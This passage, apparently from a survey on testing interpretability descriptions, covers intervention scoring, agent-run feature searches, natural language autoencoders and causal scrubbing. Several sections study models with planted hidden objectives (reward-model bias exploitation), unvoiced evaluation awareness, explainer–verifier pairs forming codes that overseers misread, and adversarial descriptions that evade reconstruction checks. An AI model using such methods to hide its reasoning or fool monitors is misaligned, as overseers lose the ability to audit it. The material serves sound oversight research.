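Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but the texts before that word share no simple pattern. To predict when the feature is active, a scorer would have to work out what the subject model is about to write, which may be very hard if the subject model is highly capable.

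*Intervention scoring* tests descriptions of effects. The subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once while an experimenter steers it with the feature. The scorer then measures how much more probable the description becomes after reading the steered text:

*S* = average of [log *p*(description | steered text) − log *p*(description | normal text)]

If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the steered text and 1 in 10,000 after the normal text, that pair adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score. Subtracting the log probability after the normal text prevents a description from scoring well just because it is a common phrase.

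Strong steering can make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model may start repeating the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence). At equal strength, SAE features scored higher than features of a randomly initialised SAE, and correct descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so some features with poor activation scores have effects that are easy to describe.

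Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, both by what activates each feature and by what it changes in the model's output. In their *input-based evaluation*, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. In their *output-based evaluation*, the researchers steer the subject model with the feature, and then with each of two random features, while it continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". Another language model reads the three sets of texts and picks the one that fits the description, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

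They also introduced two ways of writing descriptions from a feature's effects. The first, VocabProj, uses the *unembedding* matrix *W*ᵤ, which normally turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply it directly to the feature's direction *v*:

*w* = *W*ᵤ LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and each entry of *w* estimates how much the feature promotes or suppresses one token. The explainer writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. This method takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores any later layers that transform the feature's contribution before the output. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts with and without the feature set to a high value, then averages the change in each token's score. The explainer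 receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

Descriptions written from activating texts usually did better on the input-based evaluation, and descriptions written from effects usually did better on the output-based one, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating texts passed the input-based evaluation 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange, the two output-centric methods. Transluce's descriptions, which Choi and colleagues had selected for high simulation scores, a measure of how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, passed 89.8 per cent of the time but did worse than both output-centric methods on the output-based evaluation.

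Combining activating texts with information about effects generally gave the best results. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent on both evaluations. One feature, for example, is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. A description needs both the trigger and the effect to convey that the feature produces phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

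However, some of the gain may come from including more in the description. Neither evaluation directly penalises a false addition, so a combined description with one correct part and one wrong part can still pass. The judge only has to find it a better match than two random alternatives, and the input-based evaluation compares only averages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may help in the input-based evaluation because at least one word in a generated sentence is more likely to activate the feature.

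Luck also affects the output-based results. The best descriptions of residual-stream features passed about 66 per cent of the time. If the judge guessed at random whenever a description didn't help, about 49 per cent of the descriptions would have passed because they helped and 17 per cent by luck, which is about a quarter of those that passed.

### A random baseline for editing

Tests of effects need random controls too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal SAEs with versions partly fixed at random values before training. In one version, each feature's direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. On a balanced detection test, this version's features averaged 0.88, close to the normal SAE's 0.90.

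Korznikov and colleagues then used the features to edit facts. For example, they replaced some of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", which should change the country the model outputs for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The partly random SAE scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

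These SAEs were only partly random, because each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That lets a direction of length 1 gain a learned component of length up to 0.6. When the directions stayed completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts intact, so fully random directions gave only a small part of the possible improvement. The editing test detects some learned structure, but a high score doesn't establish that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses, because the editing procedure also learns which features to swap. Among tens of thousands of features, it can find a useful combination even if no single feature has a correct description.

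### Agents that run the experiments

Researchers have begun to let language models test and revise their own descriptions of features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that keeps a record of tests for every hypothesis about a feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the subject model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and uses the failures to revise the hypothesis. The measures include detection, a form of fuzzing, and the difference in activation between the two groups of prompts. Steering is optional and by default doesn't affect the ranking.

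Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared five descriptions of each feature, one original and four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time if all five were equally good. They report that a revision ranked first for 83.3 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent, 79.2 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5 per cent with GPT-4o mini. The first two results are close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the original won almost twice as often as chance would predict. These win rates are poor evidence that revision improves descriptions, especially since the final ranking uses the same measures that guided the revisions.

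One feature responded to informal French, but its original label was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". Although the label omits French, it got a detection score of 0.89, which corresponds to a single error in a test with five active and five inactive examples. Comparing activations exposed the mistake, because prompts that should activate the feature under that label did not differ from the controls. The best revision mentioned French and produced a difference of 2.53 standard deviations. Another revision in almost the same words produced −0.72, so a set of 24 prompts can also give very different results for nearly equivalent descriptions.

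For another feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both scored 1.00 on detection and fuzzing. InterpAgent concluded that the feature has several meanings, which may be right. But such small tests could also give a wrong description a perfect score, and InterpAgent's version of fuzzing makes this easier. It marks random words in activating examples and counts how often the scorer accepts them, but it includes no marks that the scorer should reject, so a description broad enough to cover every word would get a perfect score.

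In InterpAgent, the explainer also writes its own test prompts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test separate. It gives an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or descriptions of clinical symptoms, and the agent must find the best matching feature among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent can write its own texts and see which features they activate, but it never sees the texts and prompts in the final test, which include near misses such as English sentences about Portuguese.

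Tan and colleagues tested ten agent configurations on 20 concepts and compared the features the agents chose with those chosen by human experts. Their activation score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), or zero if that is negative, so perfect separation gives 100 and chance gives 0. The best agent averaged 92.91 and the experts' features 98.92. To score steering, they had a language model rate how strongly the concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain over the higher of two baseline ratings, one for normal output and one for output steered in a random direction, scaled to 100. The best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features 57.75.

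Agents are therefore more reliable at finding features that respond to a concept than features that produce it, but the size of the steering gap is uncertain. Some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, so people may have chosen them because they steer well. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features on five separate prompts to limit garbled output, but used a fixed strength for the experts' features.

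The agents' records include two searches in which Claude Opus 5 designed a test that could expose a wrong feature, but it acted on the result only in the first. When looking for a feature for cats, it found one with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "catalytic converter", which gave 24.54, and correctly concluded that the feature responded to the letters "cat". In the search for Portuguese, it submitted a feature that was more active on an English control (4.50) than on the Portuguese sentence (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese.

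### False descriptions that pass

Each score has its own blind spots. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Score | What the feature does | False description that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Active on full stops in contracts | "Legal terms", because the scorer doesn't have to identify the active token |
| Fuzzing | Active on "the" in sports reports | "The word 'the'", because the marked words are right |
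| Activation on generated sentences | Active on every day of the week | "Wednesday only", because every positive example mentions Wednesday |
| Effect on the output | Active on business news, promotes words about war | "Active on military history, promotes words about war", because the test never checks the trigger |

Requiring a description to pass on both activations and effects would catch most of these mistakes, but not all, since each score measures something that another leaves out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both of their evaluations. For 13 per cent of the features, the description based on activating texts had no clear relation to the one based on effects. Some of these features may really connect unrelated things, but some of the descriptions may also have passed by chance.

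Steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it normally does. An experimenter may have to raise a feature far above its usual activation, on every token, before the output changes noticeably. Using the same strength for every feature makes the comparison fair, but that strength may still be unrealistic. Ablating the feature on texts where it is naturally active would be a better test of its normal role, though a small effect could also mean that other features do the same job.

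A sample of millions of ordinary tokens may also miss simple but unusual inputs that activate a feature. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of features are "dead", meaning that no text in the sample activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to guess inputs that might activate such features, and succeeded with 62 per cent of those they tried in the residual stream and 9.1 per cent of those in MLP layers. For most of the features they activated, the prompt that worked was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token.

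Language models also judge the descriptions in all of these tests, which carries the same risks as using the simulator in OpenAI's test. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions and to judge them in the output-based evaluation.

Tests of effects have one advantage against a deliberately misleading explainer. In the earlier legal-language example, a test based on activations can expose the omission only if its inputs include the secret password. Steering can set the unit to a high value without the password, and the hidden behaviour might then appear in the output. Steering won't reveal the behaviour if it also depends on a second feature that only the password activates. Even if the behaviour appeared in a few steered texts, a judge who only has to choose among three sets would probably still match "legal language" to the right one.

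## Anthropic's test of whether an activation can be rebuilt from its description

Most of the scores described so far rely on a language model to judge which texts fit a description. In May 2026, Anthropic published a test that instead uses a network trained to turn the description back into numbers. If the network can rebuild an activation from the text alone, the text must carry much of the information in that activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the system a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Unlike an SAE, an NLA writes English directly. Its description covers the whole residual stream at one layer and one token of a particular text, rather than one feature's behaviour across many texts.

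### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two halves, which both start as copies of the subject model. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) is the explainer. The researchers give it a fixed prompt to write a description, with the activation *h* inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and it generates a description *z* of four or five short passages. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) is the verifier, and it has only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives *z* inside another fixed prompt, but never the original text or activation, and outputs a list of numbers, AR(*z*).

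The training loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The average runs over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions the AV might write for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the test ignores its size. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

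FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gave an error of 0.5 and the AR's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1.

The AR learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The AV learns by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated directly through its choice of words. Training makes the AV more likely to write descriptions that lead to lower reconstruction errors.

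An untrained AV writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" there. They trained the AV to write these descriptions from the activations, and the AR to produce the activations from the descriptions. This *warm start* typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

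### Readable text and true text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The AV could write gibberish that only the AR can decode, or copy the preceding text so that the AR can recompute the activation from it. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

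The warm start gives the AV a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the AV's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Leaving some details aside, training the AV maximises

−‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² − β · KL(AV ‖ AV₀),

where AV₀ is the warm-started version and β sets the cost of departing from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that this discourages text that the AR can exploit but people can't understand. However, it does nothing to favour true text, since a fluent false sentence can be just as probable under AV₀ as a fluent true one.

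Their main objection is that a description can identify an activation without being right about what it does. Suppose a description includes the claims that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish these accounts because they predict different effects on the output.

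Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well an AR detects false claims, using a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each of 40 conversations, the AR rebuilt the activation from the description written for it and from up to eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other conversations, the original description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of the original with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer reconstruction in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 73), where chance is 50 per cent.

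The angles between activations show why one false claim costs so little. The AR's reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras's theorem, which is accurate enough here, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï's measurements agree:

| Change to the description | Average increase in the AR's error |
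|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

Rewording a description honestly therefore worsens the reconstruction about thirty times as much as a small lie does. All the false claims in this experiment were about the conversation, so anyone can check them by reading it. The test might be better or worse at detecting false claims about what the model intends.

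In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also used descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but failed when Dingeto masked their content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the general subject.

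### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6's NLA on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 check the claims it made about them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication study posted on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, reports that the texts supported 64 per cent of the claims about themes, 28 per cent about named entities and 24 per cent about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the AV said a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that didn't appear in it.

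A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's researchers put more weight on repeated claims. But neighbouring activations come from almost the same context, so a systematic misreading could recur in all their descriptions. Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

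The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs trained, although longer training might be expected to remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. In the replication, which used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 rated 21 per cent of the claims plausible after the warm start but only 7.6 per cent at the end of training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found in three families of open models that training made descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. The paper attributes part of the problem to rebuilding a single activation. With squared error, the AR's best guess is the average of all the activations a description could refer to, so two descriptions that imply very different sets of activations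 can earn the same reward. When the AV was also rewarded for distinguishing such sets, the descriptions stayed useful and unsupported details increased less.

The replication team also warm-started an NLA on false summaries, which Claude wrote to be related to each text but untrue, and then trained it as usual. The NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the control, although Opus 4.8 rated 99.3 per cent of its claims implausible. A few true words may account for most of that score, because even the false summaries nearly always quoted the final word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of ordinary summaries, which deals with that word, reached 0.67. Even so, the FVE was barely lower when almost everything else in the explanations was wrong.

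Training did remove useless text. In another run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The AV dropped this sentence within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives the AR no information. False statements that vary with the text can survive because they give it information.

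In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded accuracy directly. Opus 4.8 compared each description with the preceding text and four continuations sampled from the subject model, then scored the description's claims from 1 to 9. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. Using it only for 50 extra steps at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. But they told Opus to ignore claims it couldn't check, including claims about the subject model's inner state, which are often the ones an auditor most needs to verify.

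### Checks outside the round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as sources of hypotheses and test them by other methods. One test used a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words ("carrots" became "cheese"), rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference:

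Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer. The experiment shows that the AR can turn words into a direction that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

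A second experiment avoided naming the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured something the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The model's original behaviour was also brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

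The NLA also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Its descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were really a foreign speaker. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples. These examples are evidence for the guess even if some sentences in the descriptions are wrong.

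No comparable record exists for *evaluation awareness*, a model's suspicion that somebody is testing it. To measure it, the team read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of them indicated awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16 per cent of responses counted as aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

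Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was generally higher in evaluations than in real use, and it rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them, although some of the differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracks artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way.

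The percentages also depend on the rule for combining the 50 descriptions. If each description had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 22 per cent of responses (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware through false alarms alone. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are not that common there, but they could be more common in text that resembles a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

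### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The team also gave an NLA to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew about these biases, not just that the model behaved strangely. Without access to the model's training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

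In a typical success, the auditor noticed an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found that the NLA labelled it a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training texts contained none of the invented documents that had taught the model about the biases. But the AV started as a copy of that model, so its parameters already held some of the information, and it may have recalled the objective from them instead of reading it from the activation. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but the success rate doesn't measure how faithfully the descriptions report activations.

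Even with the NLA, auditors failed at least 85 per cent of the time when they had no training data, and they didn't find significantly more of the model's odd habits. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

Bazzani and Mossing built auditing tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, another small open model. In one test, Qwen3-8B guessed facts about a writer, such as their native language, from either the writer's text or NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so they contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. In another test, a judge used the descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a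 wrong answer. Every score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores on the hint test stopped improving and the score for guessing a book's historical period declined.

### Whether the two halves share a code

The AV and AR start as copies of the same model, learn from the same summaries and train together, so they could develop a code that people misread. This makes reconstruction weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent. The colluding explainer and simulator described earlier needed instructions to hide information, but an NLA's training already rewards any signal that the AR can use.

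Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a code by changing their wording while keeping their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had a model outside the pair reword descriptions. The median rewording moved the reconstruction 2.1 per cent as far as giving the AR a description of another conversation would have. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent of that distance. About 5 per cent of the rewordings moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the others. The outside model also belonged to the Qwen family, so it may have shared some of the pair's tendencies.

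These results make it unlikely that the NLAs tested use a code based on word choice, but a code can also be based on meaning. Suppose the AV describes every advertisement for exercise equipment as "a book about exercise", and the AR has learned to correct for this. A French translation would preserve the false claim, so the AR would still rebuild the activation. The NLA that started from false summaries may work partly this way, although the correctly quoted final words could also explain its score.

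An AR trained separately wouldn't have learned such a code. Dingeto tried this swap with small models trained on template sentences, for which the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the AV and AR came to rely on some false wording. In the affected parts of the descriptions, changing a claim disturbed the original AR's reconstruction 53 to 89 per cent of the time, but the independent AR's only 8 to 23 per cent of the time. True claims influenced both ARs' reconstructions. These results show that ordinary training can produce such codes, but not how common they are in larger models. In the published Qwen NLA, Dingeto instead found that many of the specific facts in the descriptions were largely missing from the activations.

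*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles. One system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate question-answering model evaluates the result. The second model's parameters stay fixed, so it can't learn a code together with the writer, but a writer trained against it could still learn to exploit its mistakes.

A deliberate liar can avoid most of the penalty for lying without a shared code. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, and it avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty. A *probe*, a simple linear classifier that reads the activation directly, still separated the lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95. But this worked only for facts chosen in advance, in a model that Dingeto had trained to keep those facts easy to read. In an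 otherwise similar model without that training, the probe scored 0.51, close to chance.

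## Causal scrubbing, which swaps whatever an explanation says does not matter

The tests described so far mostly rely on a language model or another trained network to interpret explanations written in English. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test that needs no such interpreter. The explainer writes the explanation as a diagram of a computation, exact enough for a short program to work out which changes to the subject model should not hurt its performance if the explanation is right. The program then randomly makes as many of those changes as it can and measures how well the subject model still performs.

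### Two graphs and a correspondence

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of one number, usually the model's average *loss* on a dataset. Loss is a penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer, so lower is better. A hypothesis about how the model achieves its loss consists of two graphs and a correspondence between them. The graph *G* represents the model's computation. Its nodes are operations, such as attention heads, and its arrows show which nodes receive their results. The interpretation graph *I* is simpler, and its nodes compute properties of the input that a person can understand. The correspondence *c* pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G*. Under the hypothesis, unpaired nodes of *G* are unimportant for the behaviour.

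The explainer may redraw *G* in any way that preserves its output on every input in the dataset. For example, to test the hypothesis that a head stores its result along one direction, the explainer can split the head's output into the part along that direction and the remainder, and match only the first part to the explanation.

In Redwood's example, the model receives three numbers, and nodes A, B and C feed their results into node D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D checks whether A or B is true. The third number and the whole of C are unimportant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), this gives:

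| Node | Property in the hypothesis | Value on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) | May the two activations be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number exceeds 3 | True | True | Yes |
| B | Second number exceeds 3 | True | False | No |
| C | None | – | – | Yes |
| D | A or B | True | True | Yes |

While the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may therefore replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, giving A an 8 instead of a 5 makes no difference. The experimenter may also swap unimportant inputs. A receives all three numbers but supposedly uses only the first, so it can run on (5, 0, 4) while B still runs on (5, 6, 7).

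### Making all the swaps at once

Causal scrubbing makes these swaps throughout the model in a single run, working backwards from the output. One run might go as follows:

1. The program draws a reference input, (5, 6, 7), and keeps its correct label, "true".
2. For D, it draws any input on which "A or B" is also true, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. For A, it draws an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number exceeds 3, such as (2, 0, 8). For B, it draws one that agrees on the second number, such as (0, 5, 1).
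4. A runs on the first number, 2, with the other two numbers from a random input. B runs on the second number, 5, again with random companions. C runs on a random input.
5. D combines the three activations, and the program compares the model's answer with the label "true".

None of the original numbers has reached the output, but the model should still answer "true". If A really checks whether the first number exceeds 4, some runs will give the wrong answer, because the program treats 4 and 5 as interchangeable and A does not.

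The program repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proves that the procedure scrambles the inputs as much as the hypothesis permits. It has the highest entropy of all the ways to choose inputs that give each node of *I* its normal combinations of incoming values.

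The score is called *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(random) − *L*(model))

*L*(model) is the untouched model's loss, *L*(scrubbed) is its loss after the swaps, and *L*(random) is its loss when the experimenter shuffles the correct labels among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0 per cent means the model does no better after the swaps than it does with shuffled labels. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, so Chan and colleagues use it to help compare hypotheses and attach little meaning to it as a fraction.

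### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Earlier researchers usually ablated a component by replacing its activation with zero or an average. Redwood Research argues that this tests the wrong claim. The hypothesis that a component is unimportant for a task says only that its output carries no information about the current input that helps with the task. The rest of the model may still work only if that output stays within its usual range. *Resampling ablation* replaces the activation with one from a randomly chosen input, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks any link with the right answer.

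Suppose a component outputs −1 on half the inputs and +1 on the other half. Ablating it by substituting its average gives later layers a zero, which they never received in training, so their effect on the output may be unpredictable. If the zero raises the model's predictions, ablation will look harmful on data where the model already guesses too high and helpful where it guesses too low, even if the component is irrelevant to both.

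Zero and mean ablation can also hide a component that matters. Chan and colleagues imagine a model trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off components during training. The model normally uses component M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero therefore activates M3, which makes M2 look useless. Resampling gives M2 a normal but wrong value, so M3 stays off and performance falls.

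Resampling can create unfamiliar conditions too, since activations from different inputs may never occur together in a normal run. To limit this, the program uses the same random input for all the unimportant arrows into a given node. It could also draw a separate input for each arrow, but that would test a slightly different hypothesis.

### The parenthesis model

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer classifies 99.99 per cent of random strings correctly. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when read from right to left. Redwood's earlier work on the model suggested that two attention heads check the first condition and a third head checks the second.

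| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untouched model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The third head combines a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of each check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
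| Detailed accounts of all three heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first hypothesis was slightly wrong, but its score of 88 per cent didn't show that. Strings with equal counts usually fit the refined description too, with exceptions such as ")(()". Chan and colleagues say the method generally doesn't clearly penalise a hypothesis that names a property closely correlated with the real one. They found the refined description because they already had other evidence about what the heads do.

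The more detailed hypotheses were harder to satisfy. When the program draws a separate input for each position, the third head can receive pieces of up to 40 strings. A single piece that looks unbalanced can change the head's output, so small errors in the hypothesis add up. An earlier head measures the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end, but it also gives some weight to the positions before that one. The hypothesis improved when the researchers accounted for this.

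The percentages look better than they are because shuffled labels make a very poor baseline. The model is confident in nearly every answer, so each mismatch with a shuffled label carries a large penalty. About 26 per cent of the random strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of

−0.26 ln 0.26 − 0.74 ln 0.74 ≈ 0.57,

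and the formula turns that into 87 per cent. The combined hypothesis, at 72 per cent, left the model with about twice that loss. It still kept some real information about the strings, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the scrubbed model. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline on purpose, because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

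One of their controls gives a better idea of how much a single claim contributes. A hypothesis that described how the two counting heads use the output of an earlier head recovered 88 per cent of the loss. When the researchers replaced the earlier head's output along those paths with its output on a random string, the score fell only to 84 per cent, so the description of that head accounted for just four of the 88 points.

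### The standard account of induction, tested

Completing repeated sequences is called *induction*, and the head that finds the token to copy is an induction head. The standard account of induction is the two-head circuit described earlier. Chan and colleagues tested it on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs.

An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies information from the *value* vectors at the positions it attends to. On the standard account, the query and the values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and the key comes from the head that records the previous token.

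The researchers picked tokens after which induction is especially useful. On these tokens, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 difference, so they aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis model.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
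| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
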